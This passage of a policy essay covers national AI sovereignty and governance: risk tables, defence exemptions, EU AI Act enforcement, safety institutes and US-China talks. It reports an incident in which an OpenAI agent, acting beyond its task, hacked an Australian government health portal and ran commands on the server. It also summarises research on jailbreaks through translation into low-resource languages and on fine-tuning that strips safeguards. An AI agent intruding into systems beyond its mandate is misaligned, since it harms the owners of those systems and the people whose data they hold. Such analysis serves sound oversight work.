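| A ministry is left without any AI service | Every supplier it can switch to | Safer |
| A wrong prescription passes a check by a second model | Both models | Safer |
| Banks' trading models all sell at once and cause a crash | A large share of the models | Usually safer |
| A model unfairly rejects loan applicants | The model that each applicant's bank uses | The same harm on average, but less chance that every bank does it at once |
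| An agent breaks into a hospital's computers | One model | More dangerous |
| A model helps someone to make a dangerous virus | One model | More dangerous |

For the last two harms, the least careful developer matters most. Suppose nine developers each have a 1% risk of a serious failure and a tenth has a 20% risk. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99⁹ × 0.80, or about 27%. Strict rules that halve the risk of the nine careful developers lower that chance only to 24%, while halving the tenth developer's risk lowers it to 18%. Rules against these harms therefore have to reach nearly everyone, even if they have to be looser as a result.

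These probabilities are invented, and p can depend on n. Developers who fear that a rival will overtake them may test less, but a developer with no rivals may also grow careless. Counting lineages can also understate how many actors could cause harm. A thousand institutions running copies of one open-weight model belong to a single lineage, but any of them could misuse it.

### Governments that supervise their own AI

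A government that has paid for a national model has reasons not to find fault with it. South Korea's science ministry wrote the rules of its model contest, supplied the chips, and judged the entries. The Saudi state owns HUMAIN, whose chairman, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, is also prime minister. The US Commerce Department promotes exports of American AI, imposed the June controls on Anthropic's models, and includes the institute that tests frontier models for danger.

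National champions can also change what governments want from international meetings. Frazier contrasts the Paris AI summit of February 2025 with the earlier summits in Britain and South Korea, which emphasised shared rules and safety protocols. In Paris, French officials put much of their effort into promoting Mistral and attracting investors, and President Macron promised to "simplify" EU regulation.

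A state that owns an AI developer can inspect the weights and training data whenever it likes, which few outside regulators can do. But ownership also weakens its will to supervise. The United States had this problem with nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and licensed reactors until the mid-1970s, when Congress split it because critics thought it too lenient. Separate agencies help, but ministers who have staked money and prestige on a model still appoint the heads of both.

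### Exemptions for defence and national security

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether by an army or a private contractor. It does so because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. The Council of Europe's AI convention, open for signature since 2024, has similar exceptions.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If Mistral sells the same model to French banks and the French armed forces, the commercial product remains subject to the Act. A version that only the armed forces use is exempt, as are the systems built on it. The exemption therefore covers more systems as armed forces acquire their own variants.

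National law still applies inside the exempt area, but outsiders have little say there. Anthropic's two limits on military use of Claude were terms in a contract with a customer that could look for another supplier. A military developer may also have to keep an accident secret, which would prevent civilian developers from learning from it.

### Tests that do not carry over

A safety test covers a particular model, with particular instructions and filters, in a particular language. In 2023 researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 complied with under 1% of the requests in English, but about 79% of them worked in at least one of the other languages. That model is obsolete and developers have since worked on the problem, but the experiment shows why a regulator in Nairobi shouldn't rely on a test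 in English.

Further training can also invalidate earlier safety tests. In 2023, researchers found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on ten harmful examples, for under 20 cents, removed most of its safeguards. Even harmless fine-tuning data weakened them somewhat. A ministry that adapts Qwen to its own guidelines would therefore need to test the adapted version, even if Alibaba had tested the original thoroughly.

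An institution that fine-tunes an existing model for national use may not have a model provider's legal duties under the EU's AI Act. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally counts as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. Most national fine-tuning uses far less. The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as some medical ones, may still apply to the finished system.

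Governments also disagree on what a test should look for. A Chinese tester must check whether a model respects "core socialist values", while a European one might test for discrimination against job applicants. They could still share tests for a few dangers both want to avoid, such as models helping with biological weapons or attacks on power grids.

### Weights that nobody can recall

When the US government objected to Fable 5, Anthropic could switch it off for every customer at once. A developer cannot do this after publishing a model's weights. If researchers find a hidden flaw in an open-weight model, its developer can withdraw the file and publish a corrected version, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's computers or find out who still uses them. The flaw may also survive in models that others have built from the original.

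Closed models on isolated networks, such as the Pentagon's copies of Claude, have the same problem. Many governments want sovereign AI because no foreigner can turn it off, but this independence also prevents an emergency recall. The owner has to correct any flaw, so safety depends on whether the owner hears of it and has staff who can fix it.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) calls it possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government site. The incident shows how much a state can do about a foreign system it has not bought.

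Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent tried to get non-public data from a national health institute and failed. It then turned to the statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed other files, and left a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* reports that the agent saw non-public aggregate statistics.

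The break-in happened on 18 June, American time. OpenAI discovered it 54 days later, on 11 August, while reviewing past runs for misbehaviour, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The company told Australia on 10 September, after another 30 days, and attributed that delay to validating and investigating the facts.

The Australian government was also slow to act. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, took almost 36 hours to start dealing with the message. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for its delay and choice of inbox, but he also wanted to know why the government's systems had not detected the intrusion in June.

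The government repaired its server, set up a taskforce and complained to Sam Altman. It also considered referring the case to the police. Under Australian law, the basic offence of unauthorised access requires a person who intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. OpenAI says its models "took actions we did not intend". If that is true, a prosecution would be difficult, although the company could still face other legal claims. The taskforce is examining whether the law suits AI agents, and Information Age expects the incident to strengthen the government's case for a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.

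Australia could not easily make OpenAI hand over its logs, let outsiders examine the agent or change how it runs tests. Banning OpenAI's products would have hurt Australian customers without affecting the internal agent. The American government has much more power over American AI companies. When it ordered Anthropic to withdraw two models, Anthropic did so within hours.

A national Australian model would not have kept the agent out either. Better monitoring of the server might have revealed the break-in months earlier, and a staffed contact point for AI companies would have saved several days. Both measures require national expertise but not a separate lineage.

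### What the EU can enforce

The EU has the strongest legal powers over foreign models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of models, and order providers to restrict or withdraw them. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, so they cover OpenAI and Alibaba as well as Mistral.

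The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", including assessing dangers, protecting the weights and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A standard estimate for language models is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training Spain's ALIA-40B, which has 40 billion parameters, on 9.37 trillion tokens took an estimated 2.2 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, less than a quarter of the threshold. The figure for India's EKA-1 is about 1.2 × 10²⁴. The strictest duties would therefore not apply to many national models unless the Commission used its power to designate them individually. This is sensible if small models are less dangerous, but a small model can become more dangerous when its developers distil skills from a larger one, and the estimate leaves out the computing used to train the larger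 model.

Companies can follow the Commission's code of practice to show that they comply. Under the code, signatories, including OpenAI, should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. If the Medicare portal had been Dutch and the breach had counted as serious, a 30-day delay would have been hard to defend.

Even then the Act might not have applied. It excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI could have argued that its agent was part of an internal test, and the Commission could have argued that breaking into a live government server counts as testing in real-world conditions. The report would not have gone to Australia either, since the duty is to inform European authorities. The Commission also has little power over a foreign model that its owner never offers in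 Europe, whatever the model does there.

### Safety institutes and the Delhi summit

National AI safety institutes test advanced models and exchange methods. Nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, joined the EU in November 2024 to form an international network of these institutes. China is not a member. In 2025 several members ran the same safety tests in ten languages, from Cantonese to Telugu. They found that safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English and that human speakers needed to check the automated grading. Countries with their own models benefit from this work because it gives them tests they would struggle to produce alone.

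But most institutes rely on developers for access to their models. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos 5.1 without letting Britain's institute test it first. The network has no power to order a test, and its members' governments can restrict what the members share.

The American government has ruled out anything much stronger. At the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the United States rejected global governance of AI. In November, at a meeting of Pacific Rim leaders in Shenzhen, President Trump also opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, though he added that "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. "SI" stands for superintelligence, his administration's preferred word for AI.

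### The White House accord

Washington's approach relies on promises from American companies. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal controls, independent audits and scrutiny by company boards, and reports that the administration was considering making them binding. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) says the terms amount to telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

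On 3 December, officials met the companies to agree on dates for the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. By then it must also announce a process for controls that, among other things, keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same day.

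Such controls address what went wrong in Australia. Their value will depend on the auditors, whom the companies choose and pay, and on what happens when an audit finds problems. Shareholders have long relied on financial auditors paid by the company, but those auditors work to legal standards and can lose their licences. None of the milestones gives a foreign government a right to be told about incidents, and the accord does not bind developers in other countries.

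### Talks between the United States and China

In September 2026 China and the United States began to discuss AI risks within their trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry announced a first meeting. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, adds that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it.

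During President Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, the United States and China agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. The official accounts differ mainly in emphasis. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, describes a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with another round in November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". UDN later gave 27 November as the date of the next round.

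Bessent sets out modest aims for the two governments in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*: to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and warn each other of serious incidents. They could do all this without sharing any model weights. But sharing test methods carries a risk, because a rival could use a good test for dangerous skills to learn which skills to develop.

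Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced an understanding on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him saying that neither side would launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. China's account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites Xinhua's report that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". The Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

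VOA found no mention of the understanding in written statements from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The terms are also unclear. If a commander approved a campaign in the morning and let software choose the targets all day, both governments could say that a human had been involved. Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans would keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers far more operations, which makes it more ambitious and much harder to check.

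The incident channel is more promising because it depends less on trust. Each side benefits from knowing quickly that a strange attack came from a runaway agent and not from the other's army. But someone has to decide what counts as an incident, and the recipient has to read the message. OpenAI's email to Australia met neither condition well. The talks have not slowed the rivalry. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

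### Does sovereignty block cooperation?

Frazier expects research to move into secret national projects. Safety research would suffer along with other research, because a laboratory that cannot discuss its model cannot easily warn others about it.

Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance gives a different reason for concern, which is that sovereignty competes with safety for attention. Discussions of AI sovereignty in middle powers and emerging economies rarely focus on shared catastrophic risks such as engineered diseases or rogue agents. These governments worry more about dependence on foreign companies, or about AI displacing workers in the informal economy. The foreign reaction to the Fable 5 block followed this pattern. The programme expects this to change if powerful models start to cause damage across borders. Australia's response to the Medicare breach fits that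 expectation, though it is only one case.

The reply is that a state without expertise cannot enforce anything. It has to take developers' word about their models, and it has little to offer in a negotiation. A government with its own testers can check developers' claims, notice when a foreign model behaves worse in the country's language, and offer its findings in return for access. The Stanford programme describes a possible bargain in which the United States would guarantee other countries access to frontier models in exchange for commitments on safety and security. It thinks this would most likely work with countries that have something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. But many governments would doubt an American guarantee, with good reason after the June order.

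Both arguments are partly right, because they concern different kinds of sovereignty. Secrecy and national champions make common rules harder, while skilled testers, computers for running tests and legal powers over foreign suppliers make them easier. A country can have all three without training a model from scratch. It needs the legal powers as well as the skills, since Britain's institute had skilled testers but still depended on Anthropic's consent.

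Frazier's most practical proposal is for each government to put a fixed share of its military AI budget, perhaps 5%, into an independent fund for civilian uses such as health care. Funds in different countries could later share their results. The proposal would not limit national sovereignty, and a government could start without a treaty. It would keep some research open, but it would not restrain any government's military systems.

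Rival states might also accept a rule that requires incident reporting. At a forum in Hong Kong, several Chinese experts rejected American calls to slow down AI, according to the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. But one of them, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation.

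Aviation is a useful model because its safety rules work even between rival countries. Under international rules, the country where an airliner crashes leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built and operated the aircraft may each send a representative. In the Medicare case, a similar rule would have put Australia in charge, with American officials taking part and OpenAI's records available to both. No country would have had to publish a model or give up control of one. The treaty behind these rules does not apply to military aircraft, and governments would almost certainly insist on the same exception for military AI.
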